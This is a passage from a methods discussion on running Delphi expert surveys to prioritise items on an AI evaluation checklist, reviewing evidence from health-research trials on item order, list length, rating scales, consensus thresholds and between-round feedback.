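The two versions led to different decisions on 18 of the 68 outcomes (26%) among patients and 20 (29%) among professionals. Any two halves of a panel will disagree about some borderline items, so item order can't account for all of these differences. Among patients, though, a test for an order effect gave a result that chance would produce only about once in 40 trials.

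The evidence for professionals is weaker. They rated more clinical outcomes essential when those outcomes came last, but the same test showed no clear effect. The two groups may also have differed from the start, because 83% of professionals returned the survey that began with patient-reported outcomes and only 65% returned the other, even after a reminder.

Brookes and colleagues recommend piloting the survey, randomising the order of the items and combining the answers. Each person still reacts to the order they see, but across the whole panel no block of items benefits from its position. Randomising is easy in an online survey, although mixing up every item can make a questionnaire harder to follow. On an AI checklist, starting with a block of catastrophic-risk tests might raise the ratings of later items, or lower them by contrast. The trial involved one disease in one country, so we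 can't tell from it which would happen.

Longer lists also tend to have lower response rates. *Higher number of items associated with significantly lower response rates* (Gargon, Crew and colleagues, 2019) is an analysis of 31 Delphi studies whose second-round lists ranged from 8 to 148 items. The estimated response rate in that round was 1.4 percentage points lower for every ten extra items (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 2.5). By that estimate, a list of 80 items would have a response rate 7 points lower than a list of 30.

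The link between long lists and dropout may not be causal, because studies with long lists may also differ from the others in other ways. The estimated loss of panelists is also modest, but it matters more if those who leave hold minority views, because the remaining panel will then seem to agree more than the original one did.

A long list can also give minor items too much combined weight. Marttunen and colleagues give three examples from decisions with 17 to 27 objectives, in which the five to eight least important objectives together weighed as much as the most important one. The participants may have wanted this, but it may also have come from the length of the list. Marttunen and colleagues advise looking for ways to simplify any list of more than 15 objectives.

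### Choices for the drafter and what they cost

An open first round, unlike a prepared list, lets panellists define the subject in their own terms. But it adds a round, and the organisers must still use their own judgement to turn free text into items. In the Quebec study, 36 panellists made 149 suggestions, which the team condensed into 41 items. Only ten reached the 70% threshold in the next round. That is a much smaller share than the 48 of 65 in the Core Model study, but the open round may explain little of the difference, because half of the Quebec panel ranked the items instead of rating them.

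Starting from a prepared list is quicker and makes consistent wording easier, but the list can omit whatever its sources overlooked. Checking for such gaps takes work and may not change the result. Remus and colleagues took 45 outcomes from a review of 107 studies and added eight from interviews with 15 women in three countries. Patients in the survey suggested another four. None of these 12 additions reached the final set of five. But only one person attended the final meeting as a patient representative, so a different group might have chosen differently.

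Del Grande and colleagues allowed each panellist five suggestions. A cap like this limits the length of the list and makes experts choose from the start. But a specialist may use all five on well-known problems and leave out one that nobody else on the panel would think of. Organisers also shouldn't treat the number of nominations as a measure of importance. More than a quarter of the Quebec panel suggested having a nutrition specialist on the clinical team, but the item didn't reach the threshold.

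Merging items before rating removes double counting and shortens the questionnaire, but it can hide which part of an item people support. Patients testing the Quebec questionnaire insisted that listening to patients and tailoring care to each one belonged together, so the team combined them. The combined item came first, with support from the whole panel, but the result can't show whether panellists valued one part more. For AI tests, a sensible rule is to merge two items if the same work would answer both, and to keep them apart if a team could do one without the other.

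The drafter can write each item as a single test and keep the tests roughly similar in size, for example between 10 and 30 staff-days each. This makes ratings easier to compare, but it means splitting large subjects into several items, and a subject with many items may then get too much weight. Reporting the results by subject as well as by test makes this easier to spot. Hämäläinen and Alaja suggest giving each branch of the list a similar number of items, though a subject with more distinct problems may need more tests.

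**Low-value comparison items.** The drafter can include a few items that the organisers have good reason to consider less important, such as repeating last month's test on a nearly identical model. If the panel rates these critical too, its other high ratings mean little. The items must be plausible, since experts will resent obvious fillers. Each one also takes up time and could make the other items seem more important by contrast. Two or three, placed at random, should be enough for a check.

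**One removal for each addition.** Organisers can ask anyone who proposes a new item to name one to remove. This keeps the list the same length and makes people compare items before rating begins. But it could discourage useful suggestions, or let one panellist delete something others value. Putting both the addition and the removal to the whole panel is safer.

### The case for a long list

The main argument for a long list is that leaving out an item can do more harm than including an unnecessary one. A panel can give an unnecessary item a low rating, but it can't rate an item it never sees. If a checklist leaves out a serious hazard, a team that follows the checklist may never test for it. The Core Model study gives this argument some support, because its panel called 14 topics critical that the team had added from outside the established template.

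That is a good reason to search widely, but the panel doesn't have to prioritise everything the search finds. The organisers can first collect items from many sources, asking only what is missing. They can then merge duplicates, bring the items to a similar size and give the panel a shorter list to choose from. Because trimming the list gives the organisers a good deal of power, they should publish the full list with a reason for each removal and let panellists ask for an item to be restored.

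Del Grande and colleagues used a version of this approach. After the second round cut 41 items to ten, panellists reconsidered those ten as a single set. Support for three items fell below 70%, including coordinating patients' appointments, which dropped from 78% to 50%. Some of that fall was due to the method, because half the panel ranked the items and only a place in the top half counted as support. Each of those panellists could therefore support only five of the ten.

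## Choosing the rating scale

Experts can still give nearly every item on a well-trimmed list similarly high ratings, because the rating scale also affects how many items pass. In three experiments that changed the scale but kept the items the same, between 1.4 and 2.5 times as many items passed on one scale as on another. On any scale, experts have several reasons to choose a high number and few to choose a low one.

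### Why separate ratings drift upwards

When experts rate items one at a time, a high rating for one item doesn't limit the ratings they can give the others. An expert who rates a cyberattack test 9 can still rate a privacy test 9. Trials comparing ranking with rating address how much this raises the ratings.

Giving a low rating can feel risky. A panellist who gives a 3 to a test for harmful advice to people in distress may worry about seeming indifferent to the harm, or about having voted against the test if the harm later occurs. This is conjecture for expert panels, but Filippas, Horton and Golden (2019) measured something similar in an online market for freelance work. In *Reputation Inflation*, they compared employers' public and private ratings of workers. Of the employers who said privately that they would definitely not hire the worker again, 28.4% still gave at least four stars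 out of five in public, while almost no employers did the reverse.

The platform later began showing the private scores to other employers, in batches, so that workers usually couldn't tell who had given which score. The scores started rising at once, although the tone of the employers' written comments hardly changed. People seem to avoid giving low scores that have consequences, even when nobody can trace the scores to them. Delphi panellists are also anonymous, and their low ratings can remove a test from the list. But the pressure on them could be much weaker, because a low rating for a test doesn't threaten a person's livelihood, as an employer's low score may.

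People also tend to agree with statements regardless of their content. Survey researchers have measured this agreement bias in the general public, and *Satisficing* (Krosnick and Alwin, 1987) lists it among the known signs of low effort. The bias could have affected the GovAI survey, which asked experts whether they agreed with 50 statements about desirable practices, but nobody has measured how much of their agreement came from it. A scale from "not important" to "critical" is probably less prone to this bias because it gives experts no statement to agree with.

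Satisficing means settling for an acceptable answer instead of working out the best one. The psychologist Jon Krosnick and the sociologist Duane Alwin argued that many people answer surveys this way when the questions are demanding and the reward is small. The easiest way to fill in a page of ratings is to pick one reasonable point on the scale and give every item that rating. If all the items are desirable, that point will be near the top.

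Krosnick and Alwin looked for this non-differentiation in a 1980 survey of American adults. Interviewers showed 468 people a card listing 13 qualities a child might have, such as honesty and good manners, and asked them to rate each one's importance on a five-point scale. About 10% gave all 13 qualities the same rating, and 42% gave the same rating to nine or more.

The flat answers largely hid a trade-off in the survey. With everyone included, valuing self-direction in a child had almost no relation to valuing conformity (a correlation of −0.12). When Krosnick and Alwin left out everyone who had given eight or more qualities the same rating, the correlation became −0.47, so people who valued one tended to value the other less. The researchers couldn't observe respondents' effort directly, though, and some people may sincerely have thought the qualities equally important.

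Experts might satisfice less than the public. In the same survey, college graduates varied their ratings more than people who had not finished high school. But parents varied theirs no more than people without children, so being close to the subject did not reduce satisficing. Krosnick and Alwin also expected respondents to satisfice more as they tired, but they didn't test this. Tired panellists might plausibly give more similar ratings towards the end of a long list, but this is also conjecture.

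Specialists may favour their own field, but the evidence is thin and mixed. In Remus and colleagues' study of pregnancy-related pelvic pain, about 80% of patients rated frustration as an important outcome in the first round, compared with 40% of researchers on one scale and 23% on the other. Yet clinicians were more likely than patients to rate sexual functioning as important, even though the item came from interviews with patients. The patient and researcher groups had only 10 to 22 people each. A specialist's high rating may also reflect knowledge that the rest of the panel lacks, which is a reason not to simply discount it.

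Organisers can tell panellists whether to answer for themselves or for a wider group. Biggane, Williamson and colleagues (2019), in *Participating in core outcome set development via Delphi surveys*, interviewed 24 patients and health professionals who had taken part in Delphi surveys. Some had answered for themselves and others for patients in general, and none reported receiving guidance on which to do. A security researcher on an AI panel could be equally unsure whether to answer as a security researcher or for the whole evaluation team.

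### Three experiments with different scales

All three experiments come from health research, and none involved AI.

*Delphi procedure in core outcome set development* (De Meyer et al., 2019) reports a randomised trial in the first round of a Delphi study on skin damage from incontinence. The list had 58 outcomes that clinical trials might measure. Twenty-eight participants rated them on a three-point scale and 29 on a nine-point scale. Thirteen outcomes were rated critical by at least 70% of the three-point group, and 24 by at least 70% of the nine-point group.

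The wider study, *Core Outcome Set in incontinence-associated dermatitis Research (CONSIDER)*, describes the panel as health professionals, researchers and people from industry, so they were experts, not patients. In CONSIDER's item-by-item ratings, all 13 outcomes were among the 24. A larger share of the nine-point group than of the three-point group gave a critical rating on 57 of the 58 outcomes, and the groups tied on the other. For pustules, the share was 38.5% on the three-point scale and 76% on the nine-point scale.

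Such a consistent difference is unlikely to come from chance variation in a few borderline items, but it could partly reflect who answered. The organisers assigned people to a scale before inviting them, and only 57 of the 153 took part. In groups this small, a few generous raters can raise the ratings of every item.

*Comparison of different rating scales for the use in Delphi studies* (Lange, Kopkow and colleagues, 2020) avoided that problem by giving the same people all three scales. The results cover 87 patients in Germany who were waiting for a knee replacement. Each patient rated 19 treatment goals, such as less pain or climbing stairs, on a three-point, a five-point and a nine-point scale, in random order. A goal counted as agreed if at least 75% of patients put it in the top category. Fourteen goals passed on the three-point scale, six on the five-point scale and 15 on the nine-point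 scale.

On the nine-point scale, the same 14 goals met the threshold as on the three-point scale, plus physical activity. The count on the five-point scale was low partly because of where the threshold fell, since three more goals came within two percentage points of it. The pattern was similar when the patients answered again up to two weeks later, with counts of 13, 7 and 15 on the three-, five- and nine-point scales. The patients were judging their own operations, and Lange and colleagues say it is unclear how far the results apply to experts.

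Between the first survey and the repeat, 12% of ratings changed on the three-point scale, 25% on the five-point scale and 32% on the nine-point scale. But when Lange and colleagues grouped the nine-point ratings into three bands, only 9% had changed band. Most changes were therefore within a band, for example from 8 to 9. If experts respond similarly, one person's choice between 8 and 9 is weak evidence of which item they consider more important.

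In the pelvic pain study, Remus and colleagues randomly assigned 205 patients, clinicians, researchers and service providers to a five-point or nine-point scale, which each person kept for all three rounds. An outcome passed if at least 70% of the raters in each of at least three of the five stakeholder groups, one of which had to be the patients, rated it important. In the first round, 41 of 53 outcomes passed on the five-point scale and 29 on the nine-point scale. After the third round, 24 remained on the five-point scale and 11 on the nine-point scale.

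The paper points out that the five-point list contained all five outcomes in the final set, whereas the nine-point list contained four. This only weakly supports the five-point scale, because its list was more than twice as long and so more likely to contain any given outcome. The nine-point list was more selective, with four of its 11 outcomes reaching the final set, compared with five of 24 on the five-point list.

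### What counts as a top rating

Comparing the scales suggests that something other than length better explains how strict they are. Shorter scales appeared stricter in the first trial, but longer ones did in the third.

| Experiment | Scale | Ratings that counted as top | Share of the scale | Items that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Meyer and colleagues | 3 points | 3 | 33% | 13 of 58 (22%) |
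| | 9 points | 7 to 9 | 33% | 24 of 58 (41%) |
| Remus and colleagues, first round | 5 points | 4 and 5 | 40% | 41 of 53 (77%) |
| | 9 points | 7 to 9 | 33% | 29 of 53 (55%) |
| Lange and colleagues, first survey | 3 points | "main goal" | 33% | 14 of 19 (74%) |
| | 5 points | "very important" | 20% | 6 of 19 (32%) |
| | 9 points | 7 to 9 | 33% | 15 of 19 (79%) |

In both the knee and pelvic pain studies, more items passed when a larger share of the scale counted as top. The two five-point scales had opposite effects because one study counted two of the five points as top and the other counted only one. In the pelvic pain study, both scales had a middle point for people who were unsure whether an outcome was important. One step above that point counted as important on the five-point scale but not on the nine-point scale, where it was a 6.

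In the skin damage trial, a third of each scale counted as top, so the share of the scale can't explain the result. But the labels differed. On the three-point scale, the top rating was labelled "critical, should be included". On the nine-point scale, CONSIDER put that label only at 9. The analysis counted panellists who chose 7 as calling the outcome critical, although they had not chosen that label.

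This explanation fits all three studies, but none changed the label or the share of the scale alone. In their review of health studies, Schifano and Niederberger call the findings on scale length unclear. For an organiser, the number of points seems to matter less than how many count as top and what an expert commits to by choosing a top point.

*Content Validation of the Prenatal Evaluation and Referral for Lactation (PEARL) Tool*, a Delphi study on breastfeeding support, shows how a team can lose the benefit of changing the scale. The PEARL team chose a three-point scale, citing the trial by De Meyer and colleagues, but then counted both "important" and "very important" as agreement, so two of the three possible ratings counted towards keeping an item.

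Raters can also find it hard to tell where the critical band begins. One health professional asked Biggane and colleagues how a 6 differed from a 7, and a patient said they felt anxious about choosing between 5, 6 and 7. Most interviewees liked the scales they had used, and some valued the finer gradations.

De Meyer and colleagues suggest a nine-point scale when the ratings will inform a later round or meeting, and a three-point scale for the final decision. This is reasonable if the organisers use the detail from the nine-point scale and don't only count the critical ratings. Lange and colleagues ask why a study needs nine points if it ends in a yes-or-no decision. If the only decision is whether to include an item, a direct question with a clear label is probably enough.

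### Labels that name a consequence

The clearest evidence that labels matter comes from another trial on an online labour market. In *Designing Informative Rating Systems*, Garg and Johari (2018) analysed about 90 days of ratings from clients who had hired freelancers. Two randomly assigned groups, each of nearly 10,000 clients, answered the same question, "How would you rate this freelancer overall?" One group chose from the numbers 0 to 5, and the other chose from six phrases running from "Terrible" to "Best possible freelancer!"

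On the numerical scale, 80.6% of ratings were a 5. On the scale of phrases and four other verbal scales in the trial, no more than 35.8% of ratings were the top answer. All these scales had the same number of options, so length can't explain the difference.

The verbal ratings were also more informative. Clients were 1.56 times as likely as average to rehire someone they had rated "Best Freelancer I've Hired", compared with 1.18 times for someone they had given a 5. But more than 80% of freelancers still received "Above Average" or better, so nearly everyone would have passed again if the platform had counted the top three answers as a pass. A demanding label helps only if the analysis counts that answer separately from the milder ones below it.

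These clients were rating people they had hired, one job at a time, so the size of the effect may not carry over to expert panels, but the principle is still useful for an AI checklist. An expert can rate a test "critical" without saying what should happen if the team can't run it, so a label such as "Do not release the model without this test" is clearer. Some medical panels already define their top ratings partly by what should follow from them. *Protocol for the development of a Core Outcome Set (COS)*, a plan for a study on tuberculosis trials, defines ratings of 7 to 9 as critically important "to measure in every trial".

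In the invented example of eight tests and 100 staff-days, the experts might still give all eight tests the stronger label. Unlike eight ratings of "critical", those labels would show the team that the panel wants 200 days of testing before release, so the team must find more staff time or delay the release.

A label that states a consequence won't necessarily lower the ratings, however. In the knee study, calling something a "main goal" meant that the operation would count as unsuccessful if it didn't achieve that goal. Fourteen goals passed under that label, but only six passed under the milder "very important". Patients may have found it easy to call a goal essential because they didn't have to give up another one. The other option, "secondary goal", may also have seemed too weak for something they cared about.

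Experts could use a release label in the same way. Someone who wants AI companies to slow down might apply it to every test, and someone who works for a developer might hardly use it. A label such as "worth delaying the release by 30 days" makes the consequence more concrete, though an expert who welcomes delay would still apply it freely. Organisers can test two or three wordings on a few experts by asking what each rating would commit the team to. If their answers differ, the wording needs more work before the panel sees it.

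### Quotas, previews and adjusted ratings

**Quotas on top ratings.** Organisers can limit how many items each expert may rate critical, just as some schools, Garg and Johari note, limit how many students can receive each grade. If ten experts may each rate three of the eight tests critical, the panel can give at most 30 critical ratings. A test needs seven to meet a 70% threshold, so at most four tests can pass. In general, the number of items that pass can't exceed the quota divided by the threshold, here 3 ÷ 0.7, or about 4.3.

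A quota forces experts to choose, which removes the main reason for calling everything critical. But the organisers set the number, and an expert who believes that more tests are essential than the quota allows can't say so. The organisers can ask experts separately whether the quota forced them to leave out anything essential. If the experts' choices are scattered, no test may reach the threshold, though this would expose a disagreement that unlimited ratings hide.

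**Showing every item first.** An expert who sees items one at a time may use up the top ratings before reaching the most serious one. A preview of the full list is easy to provide and gives everyone the same basis for comparison. It is also consistent with the trial by Brookes and colleagues, where patients' ratings depended on which items came first. But people may not use the preview. Respondents in the Krosnick and Alwin survey had a card listing all 13 qualities, and a tenth still gave them all the same rating. The survey had no group that saw the qualities one at a time, so we can't tell whether the card helped. A list of 60 tests would also be much harder to take in at a glance.

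Some experts rate more generously than others. An analyst can correct for this by subtracting each expert's average rating from that expert's individual ratings. If a strict expert averages 5 and a generous one averages 8, a 7 from the strict expert becomes +2 and a 7 from the generous one becomes −1.

When every expert rates every item, however, this correction doesn't change the order of the item averages, because it lowers them all by the same amount, the average of all the ratings. It can change the order only if some ratings are missing, for instance because experts answered "don't know" or rated different parts of the list. Even then it can mislead, since an expert who rated only the most dangerous risks may have a high average because those risks deserve it.

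A stronger correction also divides by the spread of each expert's ratings, so that someone who uses only the top of the scale counts as much as someone who uses all of it. This can change the order of the tests, but it can also magnify trivial differences. Suppose an expert rates seven tests 9 and one test 8. The average is 8.875 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so each 9 becomes about +0.4 and the 8 becomes about −2.6. A slight hesitation over one test then looks like a strong objection to it. If the expert rates all eight tests 9, the correction can't be calculated because the spread is zero.

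None of these repairs can restore an order the experts never expressed. If one expert would rank the eight tests from A to H and another from H to A, but both rate every test 9, their questionnaires are identical. If each expert could mark only three tests as critical, one would choose A, B and C and the other F, G and H. The organisers would then see the disagreement, but they still couldn't tell which of the three chosen tests either expert would run first.

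## Setting the consensus threshold and feeding results back

Organisers apply a consensus threshold to each item separately to decide whether it goes on the list, so a panel that rates generously produces a longer list. In a Delphi study, the feedback that panellists see between rounds can also move items across the threshold.

### How a generous panel passes nearly everything

Suppose 20 experts rate an item, and it passes if at least 70% of them, 14 or more, call it critical. If each expert has the same chance p of calling it critical and rates independently, the chance that the item passes is

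P(pass) = Σ C(20, k) pᵏ (1 − p)²⁰⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 14 to k = 20

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k experts out of 20. Stricter cutoffs start the sum at 16 (80%) or 18 (90%).

| Chance that each expert calls the item critical | Passes at 70% | Passes at 80% | Passes at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.004 |
| 70% | 0.61 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| 80% | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.998 | 0.96 | 0.68 |

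With a 70% cutoff and a list of 50 such items, about 12 would pass if each expert had a 60% chance of calling an item critical, about 30 if that chance were 70%, and about 46 if it were 80%. The list would therefore shrink to a quarter of its length or hardly shrink, depending on a fairly small difference in how readily experts rate items critical.

In the 70% case, all 50 items have the same support, but about 20 fail by chance alone. Someone reading the finished checklist would assume that the panel considered those 20 less important.

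Real experts don't rate independently, because they read the same papers and worry about the same incidents. If all 20 always agreed, an item would pass as often as a single expert called it critical, so the figures in the first column would be 0.60, 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90. Real panels fall somewhere in between. Larger panels have the opposite effect, separating items more sharply. With 100 independent experts and a 70% cutoff, an item has about a 2% chance of passing if each expert has a 60% chance of calling it critical, and over 99% if each has an 80% chance.

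Some organisers also give items more than one chance to pass. *Guidance List for repOrting Bibliometric AnaLyses (GLOBAL)* (2026) describes a checklist for research on publication data. The team set an 80% cutoff, partly because earlier studies commonly use 75%. Any item that reached the cutoff for inclusion or exclusion in the first round was final, and only the undecided items went to the second.

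If 20 independent experts each have a 70% chance of calling an item critical, the item has a 24% chance of reaching an 80% consensus threshold in one round. Giving items that fail a second, independent round would raise that chance to 42%. The real increase is probably much smaller, because experts tend to repeat their earlier ratings. Still, an item that passes the first round by luck does not have to pass again.

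### Nine rules applied to the same ratings

*How to reach agreement* (Webbe, Allin and colleagues, 2023) measured how much the choice of consensus rule matters by applying nine rules published by other teams to the final-round ratings from two finished Delphi studies on core outcome sets. One panel had rated 87 outcomes for gastroschisis, a birth defect in which the bowel develops outside the body, and the other had rated 114 outcomes for newborn care.

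| Rule for keeping an outcome | Gastroschisis: kept of 87 | Newborn care: kept of 114 |
|---|---|---|
| More than 80% rate it 6 to 9 | 39 | 44 |
| Every group's median is between 7 and 9 | 39 | 44 |
| More than 60% rate it 7 to 9 in three of four groups, including patients or parents | 33 | 29 |
| More than 70% of all participants rate it 7 to 9, and fewer than 15% rate it 1 to 3 | 27 | 24 |
| More than 70% in every group, or 90% in any one group, rate it 7 to 9, and fewer than 15% in each group rate it 1 to 3 | 27 | 20 |
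| Every group's mean is above 7 | 26 | 24 |
| More than 75% rate it 7 to 9 | 25 | 21 |
| More than 70% in every group rate it 7 to 9, and fewer than 15% in each group rate it 1 to 3 | 18 | 15 |
| More than 90% rate it above 7 | 7 | 5 |

Different consensus rules kept anywhere from 5 to 44 outcomes from the same expert answers. Even the 70/15 rule gave different results depending on whether a team applied it to everyone together or to each group separately. Applying it separately cut the gastroschisis list from 27 outcomes to 18.

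Webbe and colleagues also ranked the outcomes in three ways, by mean rating, by median, and by the number of participants who gave a rating of 7 or more. The three rankings were very similar, with correlations between 0.93 and 0.98 across the two studies, and they agreed most on the highest-ranked outcomes. In the middle of the list, an outcome's position could differ by up to about 11 places between the mean and the count of high ratings, and by up to about 21 when one of the rankings used medians.

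So the ratings already contained an order, and the choice of simple statistic hardly affected it. A team with room for 20 outcomes could have taken the 20 with the highest means. A team that applied the 70/15 rule to the gastroschisis ratings and published only the result would have had 27 unranked outcomes and would have discarded the information it needed to cut seven more.

This order was only a starting point, because participants met after each Delphi study to agree on the final set, which had eight outcomes for gastroschisis and 12 for newborn care. Judging by the accuracy scores in the paper, the newborn set included ten of the 12 outcomes with the highest means, but the gastroschisis set included only three of the top eight. The gastroschisis meeting may have improved on the survey's ranking, or a few people may have dominated the discussion.

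The rule that best predicted the final set in the newborn care study was among the worst in the gastroschisis study. Webbe and colleagues also point out that the final sets are an imperfect standard, because the teams' original rules helped produce them.

These panels were also more selective than many that have rated AI checklists. Even the loosest rule kept less than half of either list. When nearly every item has a mean between 8 and 9, the items can still be ranked, but the ranking may reflect little more than chance.

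### Two tiers in a health AI checklist

A threshold is more selective if it counts only the highest label. The Coalition for Health AI's *Assurance Reporting Checklist (ARC) for Trustworthy Health AI* (2024) used this approach for a list of yes-or-no questions about medical AI systems. Expert groups drafted material on five subjects, such as safety and fairness, and the coalition's wider membership rated it in a survey. The checklist included an entry if at least 50% of respondents called it "extremely important", or if participants in a later round of discussion judged it so.

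The coalition used a looser rule for a second tier. An entry that missed the checklist went into a separate reference table if at least 65% of respondents called it either "extremely important" or "very important". Suppose 45% of respondents call an entry extremely important and another 40% call it very important. A conventional rule that requires 70% for the two labels combined would keep the entry, since the total is 85%, but the coalition's rules would put it in the reference table.

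Having two tiers is more useful than a single list, because a hospital short of time knows to start with the checklist. It also keeps a record of the items that just missed the checklist, so a later version can bring them back. But neither tier is ranked or limited in length, and a panel that rates most items "extremely important" could still put most of them in the top tier. The discussion route is also less transparent than the survey route, because the stated rule doesn't specify a share of votes for it. The coalition does not expect every standard on the checklist to be feasible yet, so some users will have to choose among the entries.

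### What happens when panellists see the group's ratings

*The COMET Handbook*, a guide to developing core outcome sets, describes feedback between rounds as the mechanism for reconciling different views. People who see that their ratings are far from the rest of the group's may reconsider, so ratings tend to converge.

In *"Vicarious thinking" was a key driver of score change in Delphi surveys*, Fish, MacLennan and colleagues (2020) asked people why they had changed their ratings. The 967 participants were patients and health professionals in three Delphi studies, on anal, stomach and prostate cancer. In each study, at least 84% of participants changed at least one rating between the first and second rounds.

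The team could classify 2,068 of the reasons participants gave. The most common, at 23%, was having time to reflect, which needs a second round but no feedback. The second most common, at 21%, was what the team called vicarious thinking, an attempt to see an outcome from someone else's point of view. About two-thirds of those answers mentioned other participants' scores, so roughly one in seven of all the classified reasons referred directly to the feedback.

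Health professionals gave vicarious reasons about three times as often as patients in each study. If experts on AI panels behave more like the professionals, feedback may influence them more than the overall figures suggest. However, these reasons are self-reported, and Fish and colleagues caution that participants may have been unaware of some influences or given answers they thought acceptable.

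If ten experts rate a test 9 and ten rate it 3, the mean is 6, a rating that nobody gave. Showing the panel only the mean could draw both groups towards the middle and hide a disagreement that the evaluation team needs to know about. A chart of all the ratings would show the split.

Combining different kinds of expert can hide disagreement too. If 14 of a panel's 20 members are security researchers, they can bring a cyberattack test to consensus at the 70% threshold by themselves, as long as no more than two of the other six rate it 1 to 3. If the organisers report only that 70% of the panel called the test critical, nobody can tell that all the support came from one speciality.

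*Three nested randomized controlled trials of peer-only or multiple stakeholder group feedback* (Brookes, Macefield and colleagues, 2016) reports three Delphi studies on surgery that randomly assigned patients and health professionals to see either their own group's first-round results or both groups' results side by side. People changed about as many ratings either way, but patients and professionals ended up closer together when they saw both groups' results. Under the 70/15 rule, they then agreed on whether to keep 74% to 94% of items, compared with 65% to 82% when they saw only their own group's.

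The benefit may depend on how much the groups disagree at the start. *A randomised trial comparing three Delphi feedback strategies*, the prostate cancer study by MacLennan, Kirkham and colleagues, compared own-group feedback, separate feedback from both groups, and combined feedback. It found no meaningful difference in which outcomes were kept or how far the ratings narrowed. Patients and professionals had already agreed on most outcomes in the first round, and each arm had only about 15 professionals, so the trial could easily have missed a modest effect.

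### Whether feedback also raises ratings

If feedback raises ratings as well as bringing them closer together, a second round will make a long list longer. The three cancer studies seem to support this. The number of outcomes that met the threshold rose between rounds from 12 to 14, 11 to 13 and 9 to 13, and only one of the extra outcomes was new to the list. Fish and colleagues treat the increase as a success because the studies set out to build consensus, but it is a drawback for a team that needs a short list.

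When most of a panel already leans towards "critical", convergence alone can make more items pass, even if the average rating falls. Suppose 13 of 20 experts rate a test 9 and the other seven rate it 6. The mean is 7.95, but the test fails a 70% threshold because only 65% call it critical. After feedback, everyone moves one point towards the mean, so 13 experts rate it 8 and seven rate it 7. The mean drops to 7.65, yet all 20 experts now call the test critical.

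The cancer studies can't show whether feedback caused even the increase they found, because every participant received it and no group rated twice without it. Between 9% and 30% of participants also left after the first round, and those who stayed may have been more generous raters.

The trials by Brookes and colleagues offer some evidence against inflation. In all three studies, showing participants both groups' ratings narrowed the spread more than showing them only their own group's. If narrowing usually raised the number of items that passed, participants who saw both groups' ratings should have kept more items. They kept slightly fewer in five of six comparisons, and the totals were almost equal, at 107 and 110.

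Feedback can also lower a rating. In the first round of the bowel cancer study, patients gave passing blood a mean rating of 7 and professionals gave it 5. In the second round, 79% of patients who saw only other patients' ratings called it essential, compared with 55% of those who also saw the professionals' ratings. Ratings of some other items didn't follow this pattern. Professionals rated the number of lymph nodes removed higher than patients did, but patients who saw the professionals' ratings were less likely to call it essential than those who didn't.

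Quirke, Battin and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Round versus Real-Time Delphi survey approach for achieving consensus*, compared two ways of giving feedback in a study of brain disorders in newborns. They randomly assigned 222 parents, health professionals and researchers to a standard three-round survey or a "real-time" one, in which participants saw the group's ratings as soon as they rated an outcome and could then change their own. Of the 92 outcomes rated in both surveys, 50 passed the consensus threshold in the three-round survey and 65 in the real-time one.

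Feedback probably doesn't explain why the real-time list was longer, because most participants in that version never changed their ratings. Some of the gap could be explained by the different spread of the two groups' initial ratings, or by completion rates, since only 54% of people finished all three rounds, compared with 83% who completed the real-time survey. Quirke and colleagues conclude that neither version cut the list to a manageable length.

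The number of items that pass can also fall over several rounds. In the pelvic pain study by Remus and colleagues, it fell from 29 to 11 on the nine-point scale. Together, these results don't support a general claim that feedback inflates ratings. Feedback does tend to narrow the spread of ratings, which is probably enough to lift some borderline items above the threshold when a panel already rates most items highly. A direct test would randomly assign experts to rate twice with or without feedback, which none of these trials did.

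For an AI checklist, the organisers can show panellists the full spread of ratings for each type of expert along with the reasons people gave, or they could show the reasons alone. Brookes and colleagues cite an experiment in which panellists who saw only written reasons changed their ratings about as much as those who also saw statistics, but ended up agreeing less. That would be a disadvantage in a study that aims for consensus, though showing only the reasons might help a team find out whether an agreement is real.

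### Alternatives to a standard threshold

A stricter cutoff is the easiest change, and it will usually shorten the list. But the first table shows that a 90% cutoff still passes about two-thirds of items if each expert has a 90% chance of calling them critical. A stricter cutoff can also remove items that belong on the list. The strictest rule that Webbe and colleagues tested kept seven gastroschisis outcomes and five newborn outcomes. Their accuracy scores imply that it missed five of the eight outcomes in the final gastroschisis set and seven of the 12 in the final newborn set.

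A very high cutoff favours items that nobody objects to. If 17 of 20 experts think a deception test is the most important on the list but three think current methods for it are worthless, the test misses a 90% cutoff. A routine privacy test passes if everyone rates it 7.

The organisers can instead set a fixed number of places and fill them with the highest-rated items. This guarantees a list of the right length. Webbe and colleagues found that means and percentages gave similar orders, which suggests that the choice between them will seldom change the top few items. The method works less well when ratings are bunched. With four places in the invented example of eight tests, C, D and E would tie for the last two. Means might break the tie, but perhaps only by a margin that another panel would reverse. The method also takes no account of how long each test takes, so a 40-day test fills one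 place, just as a 15-day test does.

Publishing the full distribution of ratings avoids the need for a consensus threshold. Suppose eight of ten experts rate one test 9 and two rate it 4, while eight rate another test 7 and two rate it 6. For each test, 80% of the ratings are critical, but the first has a mean of 8.0 with sharp disagreement, and the second has a mean of 6.8 with almost none. Readers who see the distributions can take these differences into account.

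Saeri and colleagues used this approach for their main question. Each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for every risk in their field. The team published the average distributions without a consensus cutoff. Assuming current practices continue, the risks from dangerous AI capabilities and from competition between developers had the same mean severity, 3.49 out of 5, but the experts gave the first a 21.5% chance of catastrophic harm within five years and the second 16.6%. The means alone do not show this difference, which may not be real because the uncertainty ranges overlap.

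In the same results, the number of risks that qualify as priorities depends heavily on the threshold. Assuming companies and governments adopt practical safeguards, the experts still put all 24 risks above a 5% chance of catastrophe, but only five above 10%. Saeri and colleagues describe 10% as a reference point for comparison and warn that slightly different definitions of harm could move individual risks across it. The main drawback of publishing distributions is that readers have to choose a threshold themselves, and some will choose one that suits them.

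Organisers can also report disagreement as a finding. Saeri and colleagues asked how vulnerable different groups, such as AI users and developers, are to each risk. Their consensus rule was met by 81% of the results where the median answer was "extremely vulnerable", but by only 14% where it was "moderately vulnerable". Part of this gap may come from the scale, because ratings at the top can spread in only one direction. Even so, a cutoff in the middle of the scale would fall where the experts agreed least.

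They also considered what kind of disagreement they had found. Better evidence might settle a disagreement about who is exposed to a risk, but experts who disagree about who should be responsible for it may hold different values, which more data won't resolve. An evaluation team could use the same distinction. If experts disagree about whether a deception test works, the team could run a small trial of it. If they disagree about whether privacy matters more than misuse, someone with authority has to decide.

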